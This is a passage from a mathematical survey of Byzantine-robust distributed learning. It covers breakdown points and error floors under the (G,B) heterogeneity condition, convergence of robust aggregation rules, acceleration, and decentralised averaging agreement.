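The breakdown does not depend on having clients whose losses have no single minimum. Allouah and colleagues show this by giving the n − 2f common clients the loss ‖θ‖²/(2K), which has curvature 1/K and a single minimum at 0, and leaving the other two groups unchanged.

For corrupted fractions at or above 1/(2 + B²), they again use α = μ(n − f)/f and set

‖z‖² = G²fK/(2α(n − 2f)).

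They then check that both scenarios satisfy all the assumptions for every sufficiently large K. The resulting lower bound on the error is

μf²G²K/(16L(n − 2f)(n − f)),

which grows without limit as K does. This version needs G > 0 because ‖z‖ is proportional to G. With constant losses, breakdown occurs even when G = 0.

Below the breakdown point, the (G,B) condition keeps K bounded. We find the floor by taking the most harmful K that the condition allows. Let θ\* be the minimiser of the honest loss in the first scenario, where we choose α so that the honest loss has curvature μ. Let C be the variance of the honest clients' curvatures divided by the square of their mean.

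1. At a distance x from θ\*, the honest loss's gradient has length μx. The gradient variance can reach (√V(θ\*) + μx√C)², where V(θ\*) comes from the clients' different minimisers and C from their different curvatures.
2. The (G,B) condition allows a variance of at most G² + B²μ²x². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the variance stays within this limit at every x exactly when V(θ\*)/G² + C/B² ≤ 1. Allouah and colleagues' Lemma 2 expresses the same requirement as three separate inequalities.
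3. At θ\*, each common client's gradient has length ‖θ\*‖/K. The steep clients' gradients must cancel these, which gives V(θ\*) = ((n − 2f)/f) × ‖θ\*‖²/K².
4. The second scenario has its minimum at 0, so the two correct answers are ‖θ\*‖ apart and some excess loss is at least μ‖θ\*‖²/8. By step 3, this equals μK²V(θ\*)f/(8(n − 2f)).

A larger K therefore puts the minimisers farther apart for the same V(θ\*), because a flat loss has small gradients even far from its minimum. But it also makes the curvatures more unequal, since C = ((n − 2f)/f) × (1 − 1/(μK))². This leaves less of the allowance in step 2 for V(θ\*).

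In this example, two of the ten clients are Byzantine, G = μ = 1, and B² = 2. The table shows the result of using the whole allowance at several values of K.

| K | Curvature of the six common clients | Curvature α of the steep clients | Distance between the two honest minima | Floor on the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.91 | 0.104 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 | 0.125 |
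| 4 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 0.91 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.58 | 0.042 |

The best choice is K = 3, which gives exactly the floor in the theorem. In general, maximising over K gives

K = 1/(μ(1 − fB²/(n − 2f))) and α = μ(1 + B²),

and these are the values that Allouah and colleagues use. K is not the largest value that the condition permits. In the example K could be as large as 5.45, but the difference in curvature would then use the whole allowance, z would have to be 0 and there would be no error at all.

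At K = 3, each of the two unusual honest clients has the loss (3/2)(θ − 4/3)², and each of the six common clients has θ²/6. The honest loss has its minimum at θ = 1, where the unusual clients send the gradient −1 and the common clients send 1/3. The gradient variance at any θ is 3(2θ/3 − 1)², and the condition allows up to 1 + 2(θ − 1)². This limit exceeds the variance by 2θ²/3, so the condition holds everywhere, with equality at θ = 0. The server's safest output is ½, which has an excess loss of 0.125 in both scenarios.

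As B² approaches 3, the best K goes to infinity and the common clients' losses approach the constant losses of the limiting case. The best K is 30 at B² = 2.9 and 300 at B² = 2.99.

As with B = 0, moving the last group's minimum from 0 to −z quadruples the floor, and by symmetry both scenarios still satisfy the (G,B) condition. The floor becomes

ε ≥ G²f/(2μ(n − (2 + B²)f)),

or 0.5 in the example.

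*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* also proves a lower bound on the squared gradient length specifically for robust gradient descent, of order κG²/(1 − κB²). With the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), this expression equals G²f/(n − (2 + B²)f). A rule with a larger κ breaks down at a smaller B, since the expression becomes infinite when κB² = 1.

### What the breakdown proof needs

The breakdown proof requires n − 2f honest clients whose losses are almost flat. If no group of that size has a nearly flat average loss, a finite guarantee is possible for every f below n/2. This result comes from a short derivation, not a published theorem.

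Suppose that for every group A of n − 2f honest clients, the average loss has curvature at least μ₀ > 0 in every direction. Let G\*² = V(θ\*) be the gradient variance at the honest minimiser θ\*.

1. The honest gradients at θ\* have mean zero, so their squared lengths add up to (n − f)G\*².
2. The clients in A contribute at most this whole sum. The average of their squared gradient lengths is therefore at most G\*²(n − f)/(n − 2f), and their mean gradient is no longer than the square root of this.
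3. If a loss has curvature at least μ₀ and a gradient of length g at some point, its minimum is at most g/μ₀ from that point.

The minimiser for A is therefore at most

(G\*/μ₀) × √((n − f)/(n − 2f))

away from θ\*. This is finite whenever f < n/2, and B does not appear in it.

Step 2 is wasteful because it ignores the f honest clients outside A. Their gradients must cancel those of A, so they account for part of the variance as well. Including them replaces n − f under the root with f and gives the smaller bound

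(G\*/μ₀) × √(f/(n − 2f)).

With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, the bound falls from 1.15G\*/μ₀ to 0.58G\*/μ₀. The smaller bound also tends to zero as Byzantine clients become rare. It agrees with the construction above. For K = 300, μ₀ is 1/300 and G\* is about 0.058, so the bound is 10, exactly the distance between the two honest minima.

The same bound holds for groups of more than n − 2f honest clients, so it limits the redundancy gap. The search by Liu and colleagues gets within twice this gap of the honest minimiser, so under the curvature assumption its error is finite for every corrupted fraction below one half. With 49 Byzantine clients among 100, the error is at most 9.9G\*/μ₀.

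Regularisation is one way to satisfy the assumption. If the clients' losses are convex and each client adds ½λ‖θ‖² to its own, the average loss of every group of honest clients has curvature at least λ. The breakdown point is then one half in the strict sense that some finite guarantee exists, but the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. With λ = 0.01 and two Byzantine clients among ten, it allows a distance of 115G\*. Regularisation also changes the model that the clients are trying to find.

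*Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression* (2019) makes a similar curvature assumption. If the average loss of every group of n − 2f honest clients has curvature at least γ, the paper's algorithm converges to the exact honest minimiser when f/n < 1/(2 + L/γ). Since L is at least γ, this condition requires fewer than a third of the clients to be Byzantine. It resembles the theorem's condition with L/γ in place of B², but it is specific to this algorithm. The slow search achieves exact recovery for every f below n/2 whenever exact recovery is possible.

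Allouah and colleagues point out that earlier papers assumed limits on f/n that depend on B or on the condition number without formally justifying them, and say that their theorem provides the justification. This claim is convincing for limits in terms of B, since the theorem is about B, but less so for problems where every group of n − 2f honest clients has a well-curved loss, because the hard examples with large K are not in that class.

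For convex local losses, they also prove that the lasting error of robust gradient descent is at most 3κG\*²/μ, provided that κ(3L_max/μ − 1) ≤ 1. They leave open whether this guarantee is tight for strongly convex losses. To answer that, they call for upper and lower bounds that do not depend on a particular measure of heterogeneity such as (G,B). The derivation above answers a small part of this question by showing that the restriction on the corrupted fraction is not always inherent in the problem if the server has the complete loss functions and unlimited computing time. It is still unknown whether a practical method that uses only gradients can do as well.

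The breakdown proof also requires minima that are arbitrarily far apart, so some honest clients must send arbitrarily long gradients at the starting model. In the example with constant losses and α = 4, if no honest gradient at the start is longer than 20, z can be at most 5 away from the starting model. In general, if every honest gradient at the start has length at most ζ, the starting model's excess loss is at most ζ²/(2μ), so the server could return that model without training and have a finite guarantee for any f.

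Allouah and colleagues clip the longest vectors before aggregation, so that no Byzantine vector is longer than the longest honest one. They show that clipping can avoid the lower bound when honest gradients are bounded at the start of training, and they argue that practical ways of initialising a model often satisfy this condition.

### What a condition number of 100 implies

B is hard to measure, and a breakdown point calculated instead from the worst-case formula in Proposition 1, B² = 2L_max/μ − 1, may be too low. If the steepest client's smoothness constant L_max is 100 times μ, the formula gives B² = 199, and the theorem then gives a breakdown point of 1/201, or about 0.5%. At that value, one Byzantine client among 201 would be enough to rule out every guarantee.

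For a given problem, the true limit can be far higher. It is one half if all clients have identical losses. If their Hessians differ by at most μ, the Hessian similarity bound gives B² = 2, and the theorem rules out guarantees only when at least a quarter of clients are corrupted. If the Hessians differ by at most 0.1μ, that threshold rises to 49.5%.

Even in the worst case, 1/201 is too low for clients with these curvatures. With one Byzantine client among 201, the constant-loss construction requires a steep client with α = 200μ, but no client's curvature here can exceed 100μ. Since α = μ(n − f)/f, staying within that limit requires f/n to be at least 1/101.

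The value 1/101 is in fact the exact breakdown point for this class of problems, by another short derivation. The honest clients' curvatures in any direction add up to at least (n − f)μ, and any f of them contribute at most fL_max. The other n − 2f honest clients therefore have an average loss with curvature at least

μ₀ = ((n − f)μ − fL_max)/(n − 2f).

This is positive whenever f/n < 1/(1 + L_max/μ), which is 1/101 here, and the previous derivation then gives a finite error. When f/n is 1/101 or higher, the constant-loss construction applies.

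If five of 1,000 clients are Byzantine, the corrupted fraction is 1/200, just above the supposed limit of 1/201. The formula gives μ₀ = 0.5μ, and the search by Liu and colleagues gets within 0.28G\*/μ of the honest minimiser. With nine Byzantine clients, μ₀ is 0.093μ and the guaranteed distance is 2.1G\*/μ. With ten, the corrupted fraction exceeds 1/101, and no finite guarantee can cover every problem of this kind.

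The factor of about two between 1/201 and 1/101 comes from the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² in the proof of Proposition 1. The proof also works with (a + b)² ≤ 1.01a² + 101b², which lowers B² from 199 to 100 and raises the theorem's limit to 1/102, but increases G² from 2V(θ\*) to 101V(θ\*). Because G and B are not unique, each valid pair gives its own value of 1/(2 + B²). The relevant B for the breakdown point is the smallest one that works with some finite G, however large.

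Liu and colleagues' guarantee for comparative gradient elimination also requires the corrupted fraction to be below 1/201 when L/μ is 100. But this is only a sufficient condition for one aggregation rule, and other algorithms can tolerate a larger fraction.

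## Algorithms that reach the floor, and the gap that remains

The lower bounds show what no algorithm can do, but not whether any algorithm does as well as they allow. For robust gradient descent, Allouah and colleagues answer this with a convergence theorem, their Theorem 2. It assumes that the honest loss is L-smooth, that the honest clients satisfy the (G,B) condition, and that the aggregation rule's robustness coefficient κ satisfies κB² < 1. No loss has to be convex. With step size 1/L, the average of ‖∇ℓ_H(θ_t)‖² over T rounds is then at most

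κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2L(ℓ_H(θ_0) − inf ℓ_H)/((1 − κB²)T).

The second term shrinks to zero as training continues, while the first remains. The server can't identify the round with the smallest honest gradient, but if it picks a round at random, the expected squared length of that round's honest gradient equals this average.

If the honest loss also satisfies the PL inequality with constant μ, the server can simply use the last model. Its excess loss is at most

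κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)) + e^(−(μ/L)(1 − κB²)T) × (ℓ_H(θ_0) − min ℓ_H).

### Why the error settles

The proof follows the honest loss through one round. Write g for the honest gradient ∇ℓ_H(θ_t) and R_t for the server's estimate of it.

1. By L-smoothness, the step from θ_t to θ_t − R_t/L changes the honest loss by at most −⟨g, R_t⟩/L + ‖R_t‖²/(2L), where ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product.
2. Completing the square turns this into (‖R_t − g‖² − ‖g‖²)/(2L). The loss therefore falls whenever the server's error is shorter than the honest gradient.
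3. The squared error is at most κV(θ_t), by the definition of κ, and so at most κG² + κB²‖g‖².
4. Substituting this and rearranging gives (1 − κB²)‖g‖² ≤ κG² + 2L(ℓ_H(θ_t) − ℓ_H(θ_{t+1})).
5. When these inequalities are added over T rounds, all the intermediate losses cancel and at most the initial excess loss remains. Dividing by T and by 1 − κB² gives the theorem.

Under the PL inequality, step 4 also shows that each round multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − (μ/L)(1 − κB²) and adds at most κG²/(2L). Repeating this gives the second bound.

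A small example attains the bound exactly. It has the two honest clients from earlier, with losses ½θ² and (3/2)(θ − 4)², and one Byzantine client. The honest loss has curvature 2 and its minimum at 3, and the (G,B) condition holds with G² = 18 and B² = ½. The server uses the median, whose coefficient for three clients is 1. The theorem allows a lasting excess loss of 18/(2 × 2 × ½) = 9.

Suppose the attacker always sends a huge positive number and training starts at θ = 2. The honest clients send 2 and −6, so the median is 2, and a step of size ½ moves the model to 1. The next rounds move it to 0.5, 0.25 and on towards 0. At 0, the honest clients send 0 and −12, so the median is 0 and training stops. The excess loss at 0 is (0 − 3)² = 9.

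### The right error but a lower breakdown point

With the smallest possible coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f), the requirement κB² < 1 becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²), the breakdown point from the lower bound. The lasting excess loss becomes

G²f/(2μ(n − (2 + B²)f)).

This equals the sharper version of the floor, in which the two unusual groups have their minima at z and −z. Allouah and colleagues compare it with their own floor, which is four times lower, so they claim a match only up to a constant factor.

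The match requires a rule with that coefficient, and they knew of none. Nearest-neighbour mixing gives several rules a coefficient of the right order, so their error is also of the right order when κB² is well below 1. The breakdown point is more sensitive to constants, because a constant factor in κ changes the fraction at which κB² reaches 1. The table uses the proven coefficients to show the fraction below which Theorem 2 gives a guarantee.

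| B² | Limit for any algorithm | Huber-type rule | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 31% | 32% |
| 1 | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 25% | 14% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.3% | 1.6% |

The error guarantees also differ. When five of 100 clients are Byzantine, B² = 2, and G = μ = 1, the floor is 0.031. Theorem 2 guarantees an error of at most 0.077 for the Huber-type rule and 0.59 for the trimmed mean.

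Krum and the two medians are missing from the table because their proven coefficients never fall below 4. Without mixing, the theorem gives them no guarantee once B² reaches ¼, even with one attacker among a million clients.

### A rule that closes the gap

A rule with κ = f/(n − 2f) does exist, for every f below n/2. This follows from a short derivation, not a published theorem. The server treats each coordinate separately:

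1. It sorts the n numbers and looks at each block of n − f consecutive ones. There are f + 1 such blocks.
2. For each block, it computes the mean m and the standard deviation s, and marks the interval from m − s√κ to m + s√κ, where κ = f/(n − 2f).
3. It outputs the midpoint of the stretch that all the intervals share.

For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and −60 with f = 1, κ is 1/3 and there are two blocks. The block from 1 to 4 gives the interval from 1.85 to 3.15, and the block from −60 to 3 gives the interval from −29.0 to 2.005. These intervals overlap between 1.85 and 2.005, and the server outputs the midpoint of the overlap, 1.93.

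(f,κ)-robustness requires the output to lie in the corresponding interval for every group of n − f clients, consecutive or not. The first step is to prove that all these intervals share a point.

1. Take two groups S and T, each with k clients that the other lacks. Since there are only n clients, k is at most f. Let A be the clients in both groups, and let q = k/(n − f) be the share of each group outside A.
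2. If the clients of S outside A have a mean that differs from A's by D, the mean of S is qD away from A's mean, and the variance of S is at least q(1 − q)D². The mean of S is therefore within √(q/(1 − q)) standard deviations of A's mean.
3. The same holds for T. Since q/(1 − q) = k/(n − f − k) is at most f/(n − 2f) = κ, the intervals for S and T both contain A's mean.
4. Every two intervals therefore overlap. Intervals on a line that overlap in pairs always share a common point.

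We still need to show that the consecutive blocks are enough. Let S be the group whose interval has the highest lower end, with mean m and standard deviation s. If s is zero, S consists of equal numbers and is already a block. Otherwise, give every number x the score x − √κ(x − m)²/(2s). For any group, the average score minus s√κ/2 is at most the lower end of its interval, with equality for S. The score is a parabola in x, so the n − f numbers with the highest scores are those nearest its peak, and they form a block. This block's average score is at least that of S, so its lower end is at least as high as that of S. The result for the upper ends follows by symmetry.

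Summing over the coordinates gives the same κ in any dimension, as with the trimmed mean, and the server's main computation is again sorting. With this rule, robust gradient descent has a guarantee for every corrupted fraction below 1/(2 + B²), and its lasting error equals the sharper floor. This closes the gap in the breakdown point for problems that satisfy the (G,B) condition.

The permitted error depends on the total variance over all coordinates, as it does for the trimmed mean. The rule also doesn't extend Theorem 2 to corrupted fractions above 1/(2 + B²). In that range, the slow search through groups can still have a finite error if the honest losses are well curved.

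### Gradient descent with inexact gradients

Gaucher and colleagues reach a similar convergence result without a proof specific to Byzantine clients. Optimisation researchers have long studied gradient descent with an inexact gradient, whose squared error is at most

e² + r‖∇ℓ_H(θ)‖².

Here e² is the absolute error, and r is the relative error. When clients satisfy the (G,B) condition, an aggregation rule with coefficient κ produces such a gradient, with e² = κG² and r = κB². Any theorem about inexact gradients then applies to robust training.

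For ordinary gradient descent, Gaucher and colleagues use a 2020 theorem by Ajalloeian and Stich. It covers any step size up to 1/L, again requires κB² < 1, and gives a lasting excess loss of at most κG²/(μ(1 − κB²)), twice the bound in Theorem 2. They find it somewhat surprising that the server can reach the optimal order of error with so little information, since it does not even track which client sent which vector. Tracking clients does help when the gradients are noisy.

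They write the coefficient of a good rule as κ = cf/(n − 2f) and state that the error has the optimal order when

f/n < 1/(2(1 + cB²)).

This fraction is smaller than 1/(2 + cB²), the value of f/n at which κB² reaches 1 and the guarantee fails. The stricter condition keeps κB² below ½, so dividing by 1 − κB² at most doubles the error. For c = 3 and B² = 1, the stricter limit is 1/8, and the guarantee fails at 1/5.

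Their remark that the Huber-type rule has c = 3 when n > 4f is incorrect. The rule's coefficient is 2f/(n − 3f), so c = 2(n − 2f)/(n − 3f), which is at most 3 only when n ≥ 5f. With nine clients, two of them Byzantine, n > 4f but c ≈ 3.33. If n > 4f is the only assumption, c = 4 is safe. The correction changes a constant but not the order of the error.

### Fewer rounds when the server has a similar loss

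Gradient descent takes on the order of L/μ rounds, multiplied by a logarithm of the target accuracy. Each round requires communication with every client, so Gaucher and colleagues use their reduction to look for methods that take fewer rounds.

One of them, PIGS, suits a server that has a loss ℓ̂ of its own resembling the honest loss. The loss could come from a small trusted dataset or from one trusted client. In each round, the server aggregates the clients' gradients into R_t as usual. It then chooses the next model by approximately minimising

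ℓ̂(θ) + ⟨R_t − ∇ℓ̂(θ_t), θ⟩ + ‖θ − θ_t‖²/(2η),

where η plays the role of a step size. The middle term corrects the slope of ℓ̂ at the current model to R_t, and the last term keeps the new model from moving too far. The server can do all this work without contacting the clients.

If the Hessians of ℓ̂ and the honest loss differ by at most Δ, the number of rounds is of order Δ/μ instead of L/μ. Large local datasets drawn from the same distribution make Δ small, which can save many rounds.

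The theorem for PIGS requires κB² < ¼, where B² = 2Δ²/μ² follows from pairwise Hessian similarity. If Δ = μ, then B² is 2 and κ must be below 1/8. With the Huber-type rule, fewer than one client in 19 may then be Byzantine, compared with one in seven for ordinary gradient descent.

### The price of acceleration

Accelerated methods carry over some of the movement from earlier steps. With exact gradients, they need on the order of √(L/μ) rounds, so a problem with condition number 10,000 takes about 100 rounds instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

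Work by Devolder, Glineur and Nesterov in 2013 suggested that, when errors are absolute, acceleration would inflate the lasting error by a factor of √(L/μ). In 2021, Jambulapati and colleagues avoided this with a method that restarts repeatedly and limits how far the model can move. Shi and colleagues later analysed a version of Nesterov's standard accelerated method for Byzantine clients and obtained a lasting error of the same order as gradient descent's. Their analysis covers only B = 0. Gaucher and colleagues report that the first version of this analysis handled the aggregation error incorrectly unless the condition number is bounded, and that a corrected proof exists but was not yet public. This weakens the earlier claim that Shi and colleagues' algorithms nearly match their lower bounds for strongly convex losses, at least until others can check the correction.

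Relative errors are harder. The accelerated method of Gaucher and colleagues requests gradients at two points in each iteration. The first point is a blend of two models that the server keeps, and the second is a trial model one step further on. They prove that it needs a number of iterations of order √(L/μ), with a lasting error of the optimal order, if

κB² < 1/√(L/μ).

Earlier analyses of accelerated methods with this kind of relative error required κB² to be below μ/L or an even smaller threshold. In the worst case, B² is of order L/μ. If the condition number L/μ is 100, then in this worst case, up to constant factors, gradient descent tolerates one Byzantine client in 100, the new accelerated method tolerates one in 1,000, and the earlier analyses allow at most one in 10,000.

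The speedup from acceleration shrinks gradually as κB² grows. Their general theorem covers relative errors up to 1/16. The number of iterations is of order √(L/μ) or κB²L/μ, whichever is larger. For a condition number L/μ of 10,000, full acceleration needs κB² below 0.01. At κB² = 0.05, the number of iterations rises from order 100 to order 500, still far below 10,000.

Combining acceleration with a similar loss ℓ̂ reduces the number of rounds to order √(Δ/μ), but the proof requires κB² < Δ²/(4L²). With B² = 2Δ²/μ², Δ cancels and κ must be below μ²/(8L²). For a condition number of 100, this bound is 1/80,000, which the Huber-type rule achieves only if fewer than about one client in 160,000 is Byzantine. These conditions are sufficient for the proofs, but nobody has shown that accelerated methods must tolerate fewer attackers than gradient descent.

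### Exact convergence when G = 0

If the (G,B) condition holds with G = 0, the lasting terms in Theorem 2 are zero. Robust gradient descent then reaches the exact optimum of a PL loss if κB² < 1.

Karimireddy and colleagues had already proved exact convergence in this case for noisy gradients and losses that need not be convex. Their Theorem IV requires

B² < 1/(60cδ),

where δ is the corrupted fraction and c is the constant in their older definition of a robust rule. Every (f,κ)-robust rule meets that definition with cδ = κ/2, so the condition becomes κB² < 1/30. This is thirty times stricter than the condition in Theorem 2, which assumes exact gradients. With B² = 1 and the smallest possible κ, Theorem IV covers corrupted fractions up to about 3% and Theorem 2 covers them up to a third.

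The aggregation rule must become more accurate as the honest clients' updates become more similar. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore require rules to work without an advance estimate of the variance among those updates. A fixed clipping threshold chosen for the start of training could let an attacker do too much damage near the end.

The breakdown point remains 1/(2 + B²) even when the floor is zero, because the earlier construction with constant losses has G = 0 and rules out every guarantee at that corrupted fraction. Together with the interval rule, this gives a sharp transition for strongly convex honest losses. With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, training reaches the exact optimum if B² is 2.99, but no algorithm can guarantee any finite error if B² is 3.

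This agrees with the condition on minimisers, because G = 0 and f/n < 1/(2 + B²) together imply 2f-redundancy when the local losses are convex and the honest loss is strongly convex. If n − 2f honest clients had a mean gradient of zero at a model other than the honest minimiser, the whole honest gradient g would have to come from the other f honest clients. The variance would then be at least ((n − 2f)/f) × ‖g‖², which is more than the B²‖g‖² allowed when G = 0. The same argument applies to larger groups.

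### When gradients are noisy

Karimireddy and colleagues use momentum to reduce the noise from random batches. Each client keeps a running vector m_i and in every round replaces it with βm_i + (1 − β)g_i, where g_i is the client's new gradient and β is between 0 and 1. The client then sends the server the updated m_i, which is roughly an average of its last 1/(1 − β) gradients.

Under bounded gradient dissimilarity, their Theorem II bounds the average squared gradient length, up to a constant factor, by

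cδG² + σ√((LE/T) × (cδ + 1/n)) + LE/T,

where σ² bounds the noise variance and E is the excess loss at the start. Only the first term stays as T grows, and it matches the order of the floor. Extra clients barely reduce the noise once attackers are present. If cδ = 0.1, going from 100 clients to 10,000 lowers the middle term by only about 5%.

In variance reduction, another way to reduce noise, each client corrects its new gradient using gradients it computed earlier. Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues analysed such a method under the (G,B) condition in 2023. According to Allouah and colleagues, the bound resembles Theorem 2 but holds only in expectation, because it relies on the older definition of robustness. Neither technique removes the error from G.

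### Heterogeneity along the training path

The (G,B) condition must hold at every model, including models that training never visits. The proof of Theorem 2 doesn't need this. If it stops at the first half of step 3, where the squared error is at most κV(θ_t), it gives

average of ‖∇ℓ_H(θ_t)‖² ≤ κ × (average of V(θ_t)) + 2L(ℓ_H(θ_0) − inf ℓ_H)/T,

with both averages taken over the T rounds. This version makes no assumption about heterogeneity. It only asks how much the honest clients disagree at the models that training actually reaches.

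Attackers influence which models training visits. In the example with losses ½θ² and (3/2)(θ − 4)², the gradient variance is 9 at the best model, θ = 3. The attacker drove the model to θ = 0, where the variance is 36. The squared honest gradient there is also 36, which equals the path bound with κ = 1. A guarantee based on a low variance measured in a run without attackers would have been misleading.

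A useful guarantee must bound the variance along the training path in advance, whatever the attackers do. Toso and colleagues' bound does this for linear regression when all clients' inputs have the same simple covariance. With enough samples per round, κB² is no longer the obstacle, and the distances between clients' true parameters determine the error that remains.

For PL losses in general, the proof of Theorem 2 shows that if κB² < 1, the excess loss never rises above the larger of its starting value and the lasting error κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)). The (G,B) condition therefore only has to hold at models whose excess loss is within that limit, so a finite G exists even for least squares, although a poor starting model may require a larger G.

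### Whether the slowdown is avoidable

The factor 1 − κB² also appears in the convergence rate. With the smallest possible κ, ten clients, two of them Byzantine, and B² = 2.99, the factor is 1/300. A run that would take 1,000 rounds with B = 0 could then take 300,000, so training may become impractically slow well before the guarantee fails. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether this slowdown is fundamental. The gradient descent bound that Gaucher and colleagues use has the same factor.

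A small example shows that the slowdown does occur for robust gradient descent itself. Let two honest clients have the losses ½θ² and (3/2)θ², and let a third client be Byzantine. Then G = 0 and B² = ¼, the median has κ = 1, and the honest loss has curvature 2. Without an attacker, a step of size ½ along the mean gradient 2θ reaches the optimum in one round. With an attacker, the median can be anything between θ and 3θ. If the attacker keeps it at θ, each round only halves the distance to the optimum and so multiplies the excess loss by ¼, which is exactly the factor 1 − (μ/L)(1 − κB²) from the proof.

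A different fixed step size would not help. If the step is shorter than ½, the attacker keeps the median at θ and progress is slower. If it is longer, the attacker pushes the median to 3θ and the model overshoots.

A server that stores each client's gradients can do better in this example. Gradients at two different models determine each client's reported parabola up to a constant that doesn't affect the minimiser. The server can then search through groups of clients and find the exact optimum after two rounds. For quadratic losses with d parameters, d + 1 well-chosen models are enough. The slowdown therefore doesn't apply to all algorithms, but this method is useless for a neural network with millions of parameters and losses that are not quadratic. For such models, it remains open whether any method can avoid the slowdown without a number of rounds that grows with d.

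## Limits without a central server, and with a privacy guarantee

The limits so far assume a trustworthy server that exchanges messages with every client. Some systems have no server, and clients exchange models or gradients directly. Byzantine clients can then send different messages to different clients. Because each honest client keeps its own model, they can also try to make these models diverge from one another.

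### Averaging agreement

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, reduce this problem to one that involves no training. Each honest client i starts with a vector x_i, and the clients exchange messages until each has an output y_i. Write Δ(x) for the largest distance between two honest clients' vectors. A deterministic algorithm solves C-averaging agreement if, for every whole number N, it can ensure that

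- Δ(y) ≤ Δ(x)/2^N, so the honest outputs can be as close together as desired, and
- the mean of the honest outputs is at most CΔ(x) from the mean of the honest inputs.

For randomised algorithms, similar bounds apply to the expected squares. C plays much the same role as √κ does for an aggregation rule, with the largest distance in place of the standard deviation.

The corresponding training problem is C-collaborative learning. The honest models must end up within any chosen distance δ of each other, and at their average the gradient of the honest loss may have length at most (1 + δ)CK. Here K is the largest difference between two honest clients' gradients at the same model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent when K > 0. An algorithm for averaging agreement becomes a training algorithm as follows:

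1. In round t, each client computes a gradient at its own model.
2. The clients run averaging agreement on the gradients, with N about log₂ t, so their steps become more and more alike.
3. Each client takes its step. The clients then run averaging agreement on their models, which at least halves the largest distance between them.

In the other direction, suppose client i has the loss ½‖θ − x_i‖². The gradients of clients i and j then differ by ‖x_i − x_j‖ at every model, so K = Δ(x). The gradient of the honest loss at θ is θ minus the mean of the honest inputs, so a model with a small gradient is an accurate estimate of that mean. Any limit on averaging agreement is therefore also a limit on training.

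If all clients draw their data from the same distribution, their true gradients agree and K = 0. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that training can then make the gradient as short as desired, for any value of C.

### What slow messages cost

In an asynchronous network, messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. A client can't wait to hear from everyone, because the f Byzantine clients might never send anything. It has to decide after hearing from n − f clients, itself included. Some of those may be Byzantine, and some of the silent ones may be honest but slow.

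This makes averaging agreement impossible when n ≤ 3f:

1. Split the honest clients into two groups of at most f each. One group starts with 0 and the other with 10, and messages between the groups are very slow.
2. The Byzantine clients treat the first group as if they had started with 0, and the second as if they had started with 10.
3. The first group hears from at least n − f clients, all of whom report 0. At most f clients are silent, so those could be the Byzantine ones. All honest clients would then have started with 0, and the only permitted output would be 0.
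4. For the same reason, the second group must output 10. The outputs are as far apart as the inputs, so the clients have not agreed.

In the published proof, the Byzantine clients instead send everyone the same arbitrary vector, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the honest clients must output that vector. The version above also works if clients trust their own starting vectors.

With a server, the corresponding ceiling is one half, because there is only one output and nobody for the server to disagree with.

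When n > 3f, agreement is possible, but C must be at least 2f/(n − f). Suppose that two of ten clients are Byzantine, and that four honest clients start with 0 and four with 1. The Byzantine clients act as if they had started with 0, and messages from two of the clients at 1 are slow. The clients at 0 receive six 0s and two 1s. Both 1s could come from Byzantine clients, so the clients at 0 must output 0, and the other honest clients must agree with them. The true mean is 0.5, so C is at least 0.5.

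If no messages were slow, each client would hear from all ten, and the attack would work only if eight of them reported 0. Only two honest clients could then start with 1, so the honest clients' mean would be 0.25. In general, the limit for synchronous networks is f/(n − f), half the asynchronous limit.

For training, these limits put the squared gradient length at order (f/n)²K², whereas the floor with a server is of order (f/n)G². The powers of f/n differ because attackers who make up a smaller fraction of the clients can pose as more extreme clients when G is fixed, but not when K is fixed.

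### Two algorithms for averaging agreement

In minimum-diameter averaging, each client collects n − f vectors and picks the n − 2f with the smallest maximum distance between any two. It averages these and repeats the process with the result. Each round multiplies the largest distance between honest clients by at most 4f/(n − 2f), which is below 1 exactly when n > 6f. El-Mhamdi and colleagues construct an attack that defeats the method when n ≤ 6f. Searching for the closest group takes exponential time. A faster variant, in which each client discards the f vectors furthest from its own, needs n ≥ 7f + 1.

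Their second algorithm needs only n ≥ 3f + 1, the best possible. It uses reliable broadcast, a protocol that prevents a Byzantine client from sending different vectors to different clients. Another protocol ensures that any two honest clients receive at least n − f vectors in common. Each client then takes the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, and the process repeats.

The table gives the proven values of C for 100 clients.

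| Byzantine clients | Lower limit | Minimum-diameter averaging | Broadcast and trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.032 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 4.2 |
| 16 | 0.38 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| 33 | 0.99 | No guarantee | 16 |

When attackers are rare, minimum-diameter averaging is within a factor of about 1.5 of the limit. The second algorithm's constant, 4f/√(n − f), is much larger. A constant above 1 is a weak guarantee, since the clients could do better by agreeing on any one honest client's vector.

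The constant is large because the vectors have many coordinates. In each coordinate, the proof bounds the error by 2f/(n − f) times the range of the honest values. With only one coordinate, this bound equals the lower limit. With many, a different pair of clients can be far apart in each coordinate, and the combined range can be up to 2√(n − f) times the largest distance between any two clients.

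El-Mhamdi and colleagues state that in synchronous networks the two algorithms need only n ≥ 4f + 1 and n ≥ 2f + 1. The second bound depends on a broadcast protocol that works when almost half the clients are Byzantine, which requires digital signatures. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed that without signatures the limit stays at one third, even in synchronous networks.

Exact recovery without a server is possible if the honest losses satisfy 2f-redundancy. Gupta and colleagues prove this for synchronous networks in which everyone can reach everyone. Each client discards the f models furthest from its own, moves towards the rest, and then moves to the nearest minimiser of its own loss. The proof requires

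f/(n − f) < (√(1 + μ/L) − 1)²,

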